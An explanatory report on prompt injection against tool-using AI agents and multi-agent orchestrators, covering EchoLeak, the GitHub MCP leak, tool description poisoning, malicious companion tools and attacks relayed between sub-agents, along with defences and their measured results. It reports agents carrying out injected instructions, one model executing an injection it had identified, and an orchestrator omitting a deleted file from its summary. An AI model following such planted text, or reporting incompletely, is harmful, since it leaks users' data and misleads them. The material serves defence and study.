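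Rashidi predicts that the attack success rate for Haiku would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's if Haiku had to use tools every time. The 11 trials in which Haiku used a tool and resisted the injected instruction are evidence against this. Newer models may behave differently from both, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The distinction between missing an instruction and resisting it applies to any model that can finish a task early.

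The study varied where the text appeared but kept the planned chain at three tools, so it cannot show whether an assistant with ten tools is easier to attack than one with two. It does suggest that the extra entry points in a longer chain matter less the later they come, because the model may finish before reaching them. The summariser's only tool result comes at step one, and the model always reads it.

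### EchoLeak

Real products have had flaws at several of these stages. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw to Microsoft that they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files, internal websites and Teams chats and adding relevant items to the model's context.

The attack began with an ordinary email, which anyone outside the company could send. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explained that the email took effect when an employee asked Copilot something that caused the search to retrieve it. The attacker could then reach everything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any internal documents the search had returned.

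*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot could not send email on its own. The attacker's instructions instead led it to put the stolen data in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data out when it automatically tried to load the image. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, although the employee did have to use Copilot.

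The system lacked a boundary between outside mail and internal data. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directed the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating untrusted text from trusted data could have blocked the attack. Among other measures, they suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them, but this has the same weakness as other markers.

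Microsoft had other defences: a classifier that screened incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The attack got past all three. If each defence independently let through 10% of attacks, together they would let through 0.1%, but an attacker who can test them will look for a message that passes every one.

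Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published their findings in June. Microsoft told them that no customers had been affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* announced another command injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot.

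### The GitHub MCP case

The attack on GitHub's MCP server mentioned in the previous section involved a longer chain. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack with Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop application, connected to a test account that had both kinds of repository.

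The attacker put the instruction in an issue, a comment often used to report bugs, which anyone can post on a public repository. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, the model read the attacker's text. It then opened the user's private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone could read. The leaked information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

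The assistant could reach the private data because the account had access to private repositories, and the data leaked through the public pull request. Invariant Labs found that nothing limited which repositories the assistant could use together, and proposed a rule allowing only one per session. Ordinary code can enforce this rule by comparing the arguments of successive calls. After the model read an issue in the public repository, the rule would stop it from opening a private one. The rule would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories.

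The desktop application also asked the user for approval before each tool call. According to Invariant Labs, many users choose to allow every call and stop checking. Even to a user who checked, a request to read their own repository would look harmless, so they would have to notice the pull request.

Invariant Labs did not regard this as a bug in the server's code, and warned that GitHub could not resolve it alone. GitHub has since made the attack harder. In August 2025, it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking any that contain credentials such as passwords (GitHub, 2025). It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary. In December, it began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025), but an attacker can still write instructions in visible text.

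The December update also added an optional lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories from the model unless the content's author has permission to change the project. This would have blocked the stranger's issue in the demonstration. But GitHub's documentation lists tasks that may require turning it off, including sorting new issues and detecting spam, because they involve reading what strangers write.

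GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a bug in lockdown mode on servers shared by several people. The software checked permissions with the first user's credentials and reused those credentials for everyone else. According to Docker, a wrong result from this check could let text from untrusted contributors reach the model.

### Comparing the two cases

EchoLeak is closer to an attack on a single-tool pipeline. Copilot had access to several sources, but the attack needed only one retrieval followed by one answer. In the GitHub case, the model chose a series of calls after reading the attacker's text and used the result of each call in the next.

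| | EchoLeak | GitHub MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Email from an outsider | Issue on a public repository |
| Data within reach | Whatever was in Copilot's context | Private repositories the account could open |
| Way out | Image that the browser loaded automatically | Public pull request |
| Missing control | Separation of outside mail from internal data | Limit on combining repositories in one session |
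| Calls after the model read the attack text | None needed | Read private data, then publish it |
| Response | Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers | GitHub added partial and optional protections |

The difference affected what the attacker could obtain and how the flaw could be repaired. EchoLeak could expose only what the search or the conversation had already put in the context, while the injected text in the GitHub case could direct the model to fetch more. Microsoft ran the whole system that EchoLeak targeted, so it could block the route by which data left. Creating a pull request is a normal use of GitHub, so blocking it would remove a feature that users want. EchoLeak shows that an attacker can steal sensitive data without a long chain of tool calls, as long as the lethal trifecta is complete.

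### Counting attacks with several stages

Brodt and colleagues looked for a pattern across 36 "prominent" studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divide an attack into seven stages, in which the attacker gets text into the context, overcomes the model's safety training or instructions, gathers information about the system, makes the attack persist, establishes continuing control, spreads to other agents or applications, and achieves the final goal. An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 had more than five.

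The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while its case-by-case table lists 22, seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026. The introduction gives at least 15, which matches the table's count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. These discrepancies hardly affect the conclusion that researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, often on commercial products.

A stage is different from a tool call, however. EchoLeak counts as four stages because the email got into the context, bypassed Copilot's restrictions, remained in the mailbox for later retrieval and led to data theft, but the model did not have to call four tools. A single stage could also include many calls, for example if a model opened ten private files to achieve the attacker's final goal. The number of stages therefore cannot show that orchestrators with more tools are attacked more often.

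Some classifications also depend on judgement. Brodt and colleagues treat text in a GitHub issue as persistent in an attack on the Perplexity Comet browser but not in one on GitHub Copilot, although the issue stays online in both cases. A broader definition of persistence would move some three-stage attacks into the group with four or more stages.

The collection provides little evidence of how common these attacks are. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish new or elaborate attacks and little reason to publish failures. The number of cases rose from three in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 21 in the final period, and the share with at least four stages rose from none of three to seven of 12 and then 15 of 21. Both increases could be explained by companies releasing more assistants with more abilities and more researchers studying them. Estimating the risk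 to a typical assistant would require the number of attempted attacks and the number of assistants exposed to them, which a list of prominent cases does not include.

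## How one tool's description can affect the use of another

Attack text can reach the model before any tool runs, because the program sends a description of every available tool along with the user's request. Suppose the office assistant's user installs an eighth tool, a calculator, whose description contains an instruction about sending email. That instruction is in the model's context when it emails the supplier's agenda, even though nobody has asked for a calculation.

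### Why the attack needs a second tool

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, call this cross-tool description poisoning, and treat the descriptions as a separate input to the model's choice. If $\delta_i$ is the description of tool $i$, the model's next action in the orchestrator's loop becomes

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$$

The model reads all $n$ descriptions at every step, even though it picks only one tool. An attacker who rewrites tool 8's description, $\delta_8$, therefore changes the input to every choice, including whether to call tool 3 and with what arguments. The attacker can do this without changing the code of any of the eight tools.

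In a single-tool pipeline, there is no other tool to affect, though a poisoned description could still distort the answer or make the model pass the tool more information than it needs. The summariser avoids even this because its model doesn't need a tool description. With $n$ tools, each description can affect $n - 1$ others, which gives $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, or 42 for the assistant's original seven tools and 56 with the calculator. Like the count of routes from reading tools to acting tools, this is a count of possible effects and doesn't measure how likely they are.

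The two counts can differ sharply. The calculator brings in no outside content and changes nothing, so the assistant still has twelve routes after it is added, but the calculator's description can affect how the assistant uses all three acting tools.

The chance that the model encounters the attack text, $m$, is also close to 1 for as long as the user keeps the tool, but text planted in a later tool result often went unread in Rashidi's trials. The main difficulty for an attacker who poisons a description is getting the tool installed.

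Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described a demonstration in which the coding assistant Cursor was connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a calculator. Because of the calculator's description, Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require Cursor to call the calculator, so the user would see only a call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its arguments.

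### Malicious tools and honest tools

In the supplier example, the attacker wrote a malicious invitation but did not control the calendar tool. In description poisoning, the attacker writes the tool or takes over the server that supplies its description. A malicious tool can mislead the model through its description, and it also receives any arguments the model passes to it and controls the result it returns.

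Malicious tool descriptions and injected tool results need different defences. If the attack is in a calculator's description, removing the calculator ends it. If an honest calendar tool returns an attacker's instructions, removing the tool doesn't stop the attacker, who can send them by email instead. A filter that checks tool results for injected instructions would miss the calculator attack because it never examines the tool's description.

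Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often malicious tools succeed. In July 2026, they tested 18 models through 11 agent frameworks (software libraries that connect models to tools) and one direct connection. Each test included a legitimate server offering five file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Of the 45 attack scenarios, 26 used the malicious tool's description and the rest used other channels, such as its results.

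Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Success usually meant that the model made the tool call the attacker wanted. The researchers confirmed that the secret left the system in only 12% of successful attacks, partly because in about half of them the model called dummy tools that sent nothing.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions, and attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of framework. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection but still carried it out. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. The study did not vary the honest server's tools, so it does not show whether attacks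 succeed more often as honest tools are added.

### Malicious tools that offer to help

A tool's description can be malicious without containing an obvious instruction. Models choose tools based on what the descriptions claim, so an attacker can get a tool called by describing it as useful alongside another one. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Les Dissonances*. They define an agent's control flow as the order in which it executes individual tools during a task. In the supplier task, the control flow is calendar, then documents, then email.

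The attack inserts a malicious tool immediately before or after a legitimate target. A malicious tool that runs first can alter the target's input, and one that runs afterwards can alter its output before the model uses it. In either position, the tool can collect data that the model passes to it. In their talk on the paper, Li, Cui and colleagues attributed the problem partly to models' tendency to call a tool even when they could answer without one.

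Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to test tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular agent frameworks. They collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025 and tested the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment. For each tested tool, a model wrote one companion tool to run before it and another to run after it. An agent using GPT-4o then attempted five tasks with the companion tool in each position. They counted the tested tool as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once.

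| Outcome | LangChain (37 tools) | Llama-Index (29 tools) | All 66 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion entered the workflow | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Companion collected data | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Companion altered information | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper rounds the first two totals down to 75% and 72%. The counts show that the 72% and 68% are shares of all 66 tools, although the paper's introduction presents them as shares of the hijacked tools. Of the 50 hijacked tools, companions collected data from 96% and altered information for 90%.

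Counting one success as enough produces high figures, since a companion that entered the workflow only one time in five would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The 76% therefore describes how many tools the attack can affect, not how often it works. But many companions worked reliably. Among hijacked targets, the median success rate was 100% for companions that ran before the target. For those that ran after it, the median was 60% on LangChain and 80% on Llama-Index. The attack exploits how the model chooses tools, so the results do not mean that the target tools had faulty code.

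Li and colleagues assume that the developer has already added the malicious tool. They consider this realistic because LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in bundles, outside contributors write many tools, and some platforms publish them without review. The malicious tool also performs its advertised function, which gives a developer a reason to keep it. In the 2025 version of the paper, Li, Liao and Cui add that the attacker does not need to know how the agent works or which model it uses. But they did not test whether developers would install such a tool, so these percentages apply only after installation. A company that writes and hosts all its own tools would be much less exposed.

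GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it is uncertain whether newer models are more or less vulnerable. On LangChain, companion tools that ran first succeeded in 75% of attempts with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with Llama-4-Scout, which often made invalid tool calls. Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more exposed because they better understand why two tools belong together. But three models are weak evidence for a trend, and the newest Claude models were among the most resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

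However, the two studies used different kinds of attack. In Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, the attack was typically meant to make the model send a secret file to an outsider, and Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 tests, citing the poisoned description. A companion tool with a plausible function gives a model less reason to refuse, so a model that resists Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks may not resist the other study's.

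Existing defences had little effect on companion tools. On ten hijacked targets, Li and colleagues tested four defences, including markers around tool results and a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Companions that ran first entered the workflow in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. The classifier had no injected instructions to detect because the companions returned ordinary-looking data. The attack also worked against IsolateGPT and ACE, two designs that keep tools apart, since both still use descriptions to choose tools.

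### The same text in a result and in a description

AgentDojo places its attack text only in tool results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) tested whether this gives a misleading picture of a model's security. Across the benchmark's four suites, the researchers gave each of 13 models an attacker-controlled tool and put identical text either in the tool's description or at the end of its results. They kept the tasks and the test for success the same.

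| Average attack success | Text in results | Text in description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Moving the attack text from tool results to tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen models. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would reverse. Knowing which of two models better resisted attacks in results was therefore almost no help in predicting which would better resist attacks in descriptions.

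The average rates show that tool descriptions are not generally more dangerous than tool results. The researchers also calculated how far testing only results would underestimate the higher of each model's two attack success rates. The median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points, but the mean was 9.1, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. These were also the only two models with success rates below 10% for attacks in results. A developer who chose the safest model by that test would have picked GPT-5.4, which resisted all 403 attacks in results but followed more than a quarter of those in descriptions.

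One possible explanation is that developers have trained some models to ignore instructions in tool results, while models still have to follow descriptions to use tools correctly. The study did not test this. Attacks in results may also have succeeded less often partly because the model rarely called the attacker's tool, and so rarely saw the attack text. That text was also written as a condition for using the tool, which makes more sense in a description than in a result that arrives after the tool has run.

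Both conditions used a malicious tool, so the comparison is not strictly between a malicious tool and an honest one that returns hostile content. It also used one main attack text. In a smaller test outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable to descriptions and GPT-4.1 to results, but Llama-3.3-70B, which had been more vulnerable to results, was now more vulnerable to descriptions. Developers should therefore test a model in the system where they plan to use it.

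Testers do not have to run every attack in both places. When the researchers tried five attacks in both and used the more successful place for the rest, the average success rate was 44.1%. This was close to the 46.5% they would have found by always choosing the more successful place, and well above the 37.5% from tool results alone.

### Reviewing and pinning descriptions

The simplest defence is to read a tool's description before installing it. Many applications make this difficult by showing users only a short summary of what the model receives. In its Cursor demonstrations, Invariant Labs found that the approval window also hid part of the tool's input, including a stolen security key. It recommends showing users the full description and clearly marking the parts intended for the model.

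A server can replace a harmless tool description with a malicious one after installation, so approving the description at installation is not enough. This attack is called a rug pull, and Invariant Labs recommends pinning to prevent it. The client calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text, and compares it with the hash of any description it receives later. If even one character has changed, the hashes differ, and the client can block the tool until someone reviews the new text.

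Li and colleagues point out that a tool can download its description from a remote server when it starts, so reviewing or pinning the published code may miss the text that reaches the model. Even pinning the description does not help if it was malicious when approved, or if the server changes the tool's results but not its description. Legitimate updates also trigger a new review, adding to the requests that many users already approve without checking.

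Software can do some of the reviewing. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions, tools that interfere with others, and rug pulls. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searched for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. In a directory of 1,000 tools, ten of them malicious, a scanner with those rates would catch about four of the malicious tools and reject about 71 harmless ones.

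Honest and malicious descriptions can look alike. Li, Liao and Cui found popular tools whose descriptions emphatically tell the model to always use them. Many honest tools also have good reasons to mention another tool, while a malicious companion tool's description may contain no suspicious wording. The researchers suggest checking whether a tool's code matches its description, but this helps little when most of the code runs on the attacker's server.

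Requiring unique tool names can also help. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to register duplicates, which blocked many of the 14 scenarios in which a malicious tool copied a legitimate tool's name. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the framework's below-average attack success rate of 16.6% to this rule, but an attacker can get around it by choosing another name.

### Removing tools the task does not need

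A description cannot affect the model if the program leaves it out of the model's context. A tool filter uses a model to select the tools that the user's request requires and hides the others. For the supplier task, it would keep the calendar, documents and email and remove the calculator along with its poisoned description.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested such a filter with three models on AgentDojo's banking suite. Attack success fell from 51.1% to zero for attacks in tool descriptions and from 18.1% to zero for attacks in tool results. But utility without an attack fell from 64.6% to 27.1%, because the filter also removed tools that the tasks needed. Two defences that changed only the prompt preserved utility but did not protect against poisoned descriptions. Repeating the user's request left attack success at 54.6%, and putting markers around tool results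 left it at 53.9%.

The filter's performance varies with the attack and the system. When Shi and colleagues tested filtering with GPT-4o on all four suites, it reduced attack success from 42% to 10%, but also reduced utility from 78% to 69%. In Li and colleagues' tests, companions that ran first still entered the workflow in 67% of attempts. A filter can easily exclude a calculator from the supplier task, but a companion is harder to exclude because it is designed to look relevant.

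### Tool-Guard

Shi and colleagues designed Tool-Guard to block a description's influence without hiding tools from the model permanently. It divides the tools into two lists, "Influenced" and "Others", and plans each step as follows:

1. At the start, every tool is in Others.
2. The program asks the model for the next action twice, each time with the descriptions from only one list. The model can answer that no tool is suitable.
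3. If both answers propose a tool, the program selects one by a fixed rule or at random.
4. A model checks whether the proposed tool fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results.
5. If the call passes, the program runs it. Otherwise, the program moves the proposed tool to Influenced and plans again, with at most three attempts for the same call.

In the office assistant, suppose the calculator's description makes the model propose an email to a stranger. The address appears in neither the user's request nor the calendar, so the call fails the check and the program moves the email tool to the Influenced list. The email tool is not malicious, and the calculator is not on that list. When the model plans again, it can choose the email tool without reading the calculator's description and send the agenda to the right people. For tools provided over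 MCP, the program can divide the lists by server, which keeps all of one supplier's descriptions together.

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo by poisoning about 40% of the tools in each suite, choosing ones that the model rarely used. The attacker's goals involved other tools, such as the one for sending money. They compared Tool-Guard with several defences, including Drift and Progent, which generate security rules for each task. The results for GPT-4o were:

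| Defence | Attack success without → with defence | Utility without an attack, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the model to ignore possible injections | 42% → 20% | 80% → 76% |
| Tool filter | 42% → 10% | 78% → 69% |
| Repeating the user's request | 39% → 43% | 76% → 86% |
| Drift | 21% → 25% | 76% → 68% |
| Progent | 32% → 20% | 73% → 43% |
| Tool-Guard | 43% → 2% | 76% → 72% |

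The starting rates differ partly because the researchers adapted the attack text to Drift and Progent. Each average covers 97 tasks, so Tool-Guard's 2% represents two successful attacks. Across five models, attack success with Tool-Guard ranged from 0% to 2%. However, the test used only one attack goal per suite, and all five models are now old.

Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as the undefended system and took about 3.7 times as long. In the banking suite, the average task without an attack took 15 seconds instead of 4. That delay might be acceptable for a payment but irritating for a calendar query.

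The check before each call appears to account for most of the blocking. When Shi and colleagues removed the two lists and kept the check, attack success stayed at 2%, but utility fell from 72% to 56% without an attack and from 59% to 27% under attack. The lists mainly help the model find a legitimate way to continue after the program rejects a call.

The experiments also may not have fully separated the descriptions. The method calls for two separate queries, but the prompt template in the paper's appendix includes both lists and an instruction to choose from only one. If the experiments used that template, the poisoned descriptions remained in the model's context, and the separation depended on the model following that instruction.

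The check relies on a model's judgement, so it can make mistakes. With GPT-4o, it had trouble when a legitimate task resembled the attacker's goal, such as when the user wanted to send someone a summary of an article and the attacker wanted messages posted to a public channel. Companion tools could be even harder to detect, because they fit the task and require data already in the context. Shi and colleagues did not test Tool-Guard against them, but a call to a companion tool might well pass both parts of the check.

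## Orchestrators that pass work to other agents

In the examples so far, the office assistant's model has called every tool itself. In many larger systems, an orchestrator passes parts of the task to sub-agents, each with its own model, context and tools, and combines their answers. This can keep hostile text away from tools that could do harm, but it can also hide where the text came from.

### How a handover works

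The orchestrator calls a sub-agent much as it calls a tool, by sending an argument $u_t$ and receiving feedback $f_t$. In between, the sub-agent runs a loop of its own, in which

$$q' = u_t, \qquad f_t = y'$$

Here $q'$ is the task at the start of the sub-agent's history, where the user's request would normally be, and $y'$ is the sub-agent's final answer. A calendar tool returns whatever the calendar contains, whereas a calendar sub-agent returns text that a model wrote after reading the calendar, and the orchestrator can't identify which parts came from a stranger's invitation.

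Suppose the office assistant's developer assigns the calendar, the documents and outgoing email to three separate sub-agents, and the attacker's invitation in the supplier task contains an instruction to send a confidential contract to an outside address.

1. The orchestrator asks the calendar agent for the details of the meeting.
2. The calendar agent reads the invitation, including the attacker's request.
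3. The calendar agent reports the time, the attendees and, as if it were another fact about the meeting, that an outside reviewer needs the contract.
4. The orchestrator accepts the report and asks the documents agent for the agenda and the contract.
5. The orchestrator tells the email agent to send both, and the email agent complies.

The calendar agent could not send anything, and the email agent never received the invitation. The attack works because neither the calendar agent's report nor the orchestrator's instruction identifies where the request came from.

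Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the second loss in the company's coding assistant. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs a classifier that can block the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The classifier runs again before the results return, in case the sub-agent was compromised by something it read. This second check reviews everything the sub-agent did, but if it finds a problem it only adds a warning to the results, and the orchestrator decides what to do with them.

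A handover also gives the attack more chances to fail. The calendar agent has to repeat the attacker's request, the orchestrator has to act on it and the email agent has to comply. If each did so half the time, independently, the attack would succeed one time in eight. Whether dividing the work helps or hinders an attacker depends on how much more readily the later models comply when they can't tell where the request came from.

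### Do models trust each other's reports?

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe sub-agents as confused deputies in Hardy's sense, because they pass on an attacker's requests as the output of a trusted agent. They tested three open-source frameworks with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. Their hostile web pages imitated error reports, which orchestrators use to decide what to do next. On average across models, the systems ran harmful code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. Ordinary injected instructions worked in at most 1% of trials. Sometimes one sub-agent refused a request and another carried it out. The researchers did not test the false error reports on a single agent, which might also have acted on them.

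*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models with access to a command terminal, and 15 of them ran a harmful command planted in a document. When the agent that read the document had no terminal and had to ask a second agent to run the command, all 18 models ran it. The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. However, they counted a model as vulnerable after one success in up to 18 attempts. The second agent's only job was also to carry out the instructions it received, which could explain its compliance without any special trust in other agents.

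*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers planted instructions in a company database that a data agent read, and a second sub-agent could send email. When Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role, no attack succeeded. When it remained the orchestrator but the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the sub-agents, private data leaked about once in every 6 to 16 attempts. The data agent had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator no longer recognised it as an attack. When GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the sub-agents, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 attempts. A strong orchestrator therefore gave poor protection when a weaker model read the planted instructions.

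Naik and colleagues also tested the data agent alone and under an orchestrator, using attacks designed to copy private records into a public table. With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded about once in 167 to 250 attempts on the agent alone and once in 42 to 63 with the orchestrator, depending on the size of the database. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator made little difference on the smallest database and made successful attacks rarer on the larger ones. The effect of adding an orchestrator depended on the model, at least among models of that age.

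Asking a second agent to check the first one's work may not help if both agents read the same page. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user wanted programming advice from a page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent deleted the file and returned the advice. A second sub-agent, assigned to check the first, confirmed that the advice matched the page but also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file. This is a single case and does not show how often such checks fail.

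The security firm AppOmni found a similar weakness in the default settings of Now Assist, an assistant that companies use to handle support tickets in ServiceNow's software. Using an account with few privileges, AppOmni's researcher planted text in a ticket. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the researcher's ticket. The agents had the administrator's privileges, and the default settings had put them in the same team and let them find each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it.

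### Fourteen routes through six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks at different points in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. The system had an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 attack routes and made 50 attempts on each. They counted an attempt as successful if the targeted agent did something outside its permitted role.

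Three routes went through the user's input and four through tool results or tool descriptions. Another four used messages between agents, for example by making one agent's answer look like a system message to the next. The last three disrupted the orchestrator's coordination, for instance by making it send work to the wrong agent or preventing it from stopping.

Paul and Nandy then tested four defences:

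- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, with a record of which agents contributed to it. Receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- Sanitising checks the format and length of whatever enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- Role permissions limit each agent to the tools its job requires, with enforcement outside the model.
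- Anomaly detection uses a monitoring agent to flag messages that depart from the expected pattern of work.

| Attack success | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With role permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
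| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

They report that all four defences together reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. No single defence worked well against every category of attack, which is a reasonable argument for combining them.

The exact figures are less reliable. The overall rate should be the average of the category rates, weighted by the number of routes in each. For the undefended system this gives 31.2%, as reported, but with all four defences it gives

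$$\frac{3(3.8) + 4(4.6) + 4(1.2) + 3(3.4)}{14} = 3.2\%$$

The reported 4.2% makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does. The rates of 2.8% and 1.2% are also inconsistent with 50 attempts on each of four routes, which should make each category's rate a multiple of 0.5%. Sanitising left the rate for attacks through messages between agents at 31%, although it was supposed to check those messages.

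The study used three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest success rate among them for each route. The 31.2% therefore combines the worst results of different models, and any one of the three systems may have had a lower rate. Paul and Nandy also refined their attack texts against the instructions in the agents' prompts but did not adapt them to the four defences, which probably widened the gap between defended and undefended systems.

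The study had no single-agent system for comparison, so it cannot show that six agents are riskier than one. Attacks succeeded most often through tool results, which a single agent also has to read. The two attack categories specific to multi-agent systems had lower success rates. Those tests may also have started with an agent that was already compromised, in which case an outsider would first have to compromise it. If the chance of doing so is 43% and the chance of then influencing the next agent is 31%, the combined chance is about 13%, assuming the two are independent.

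### What a signature proves

The sender signs a message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Signatures protect against an attacker who can insert messages into the system, alter them in transit or pose as one of the agents.

In the supplier example, the calendar agent wrote the report about the contract and nobody altered it afterwards, so the program would sign it and the orchestrator would find the signature valid. Signing cannot help when a genuine sender has been misled by something it read. It also cannot stop an agent from acting on a hostile tool result itself, and attacks through tool results stayed at 43% when signing was the only added defence.

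This makes the fall from 31% to 2.8% hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say signing stops a compromised agent from planting instructions in its answers, because an attacker cannot forge a signature with injected text. But a compromised agent doesn't need to forge one if the program signs everything the agent writes. The result would make sense if the tests inserted attack messages without the agent's signature, which is an easier attack to stop. Their explanation also doesn't cover one of the four message routes, in which an agent floods the next one's context with text. If signing had left that route at its original 28%, the category's average could not have fallen below 7%.

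The record of contributors could be more useful than the signature if it also listed outside sources. If the record showed that the report was based on a stranger's invitation, a program could reject the report as grounds for sending a contract, even if the signature was valid.

### Amazon Bedrock

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a 2026 examination of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building applications in which several agents work together. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a sample application that Amazon provides for training. In it, a supervisor agent handled questions about home energy with help from three other agents, which forecast consumption, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. All the agents used Amazon's Nova Premier model.

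The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chat window, so these were direct injections. Unit 42 first worked out how the application distributed requests and what each collaborator did, then worded requests to reach a chosen one. The agents disclosed details of their tools and paraphrased versions of their instructions. The solar agent also created a support ticket with a false claim for a refund and free credits.

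Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The researchers had not enabled two of its protections, a pre-processing step that screens requests before they reach the agents and a guardrail that filters for prompt attacks. Amazon suggested turning on the guardrail, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped all the attacks. The default version of the pre-processing step also blocked them when properly configured. The researchers do not describe rewriting the attacks to get past either protection, so an attacker who did so might still succeed.

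The examination shows that a user can reach a specialised agent through a supervisor, but it does not show that the supervisor made the application easier to attack. A single agent with the same ticket tool might have accepted the false claim directly, without the attacker having to find out which collaborator to target.

### Sub-agents as a safeguard

If the agent that reads outside text cannot do anything harmful, an attacker gains little by taking control of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends isolated sub-agents for this reason. It assumes an attacker can take over any of these sub-agents, so the design must prevent them from calling arbitrary tools.

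Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simple version of this idea on an open-source agent platform. Of 22,899 attack emails from an earlier competition, 649 (2.8%) succeeded against a single agent that used GPT-5 mini and could both read and send email. Cheng and Tsao then divided the work between a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary. Two of the same 649 attacks (0.3%) succeeded against this pair, and none did when the reader also had to write its summary in fixed fields. With fixed fields but no division of work, 92 (14%) succeeded.

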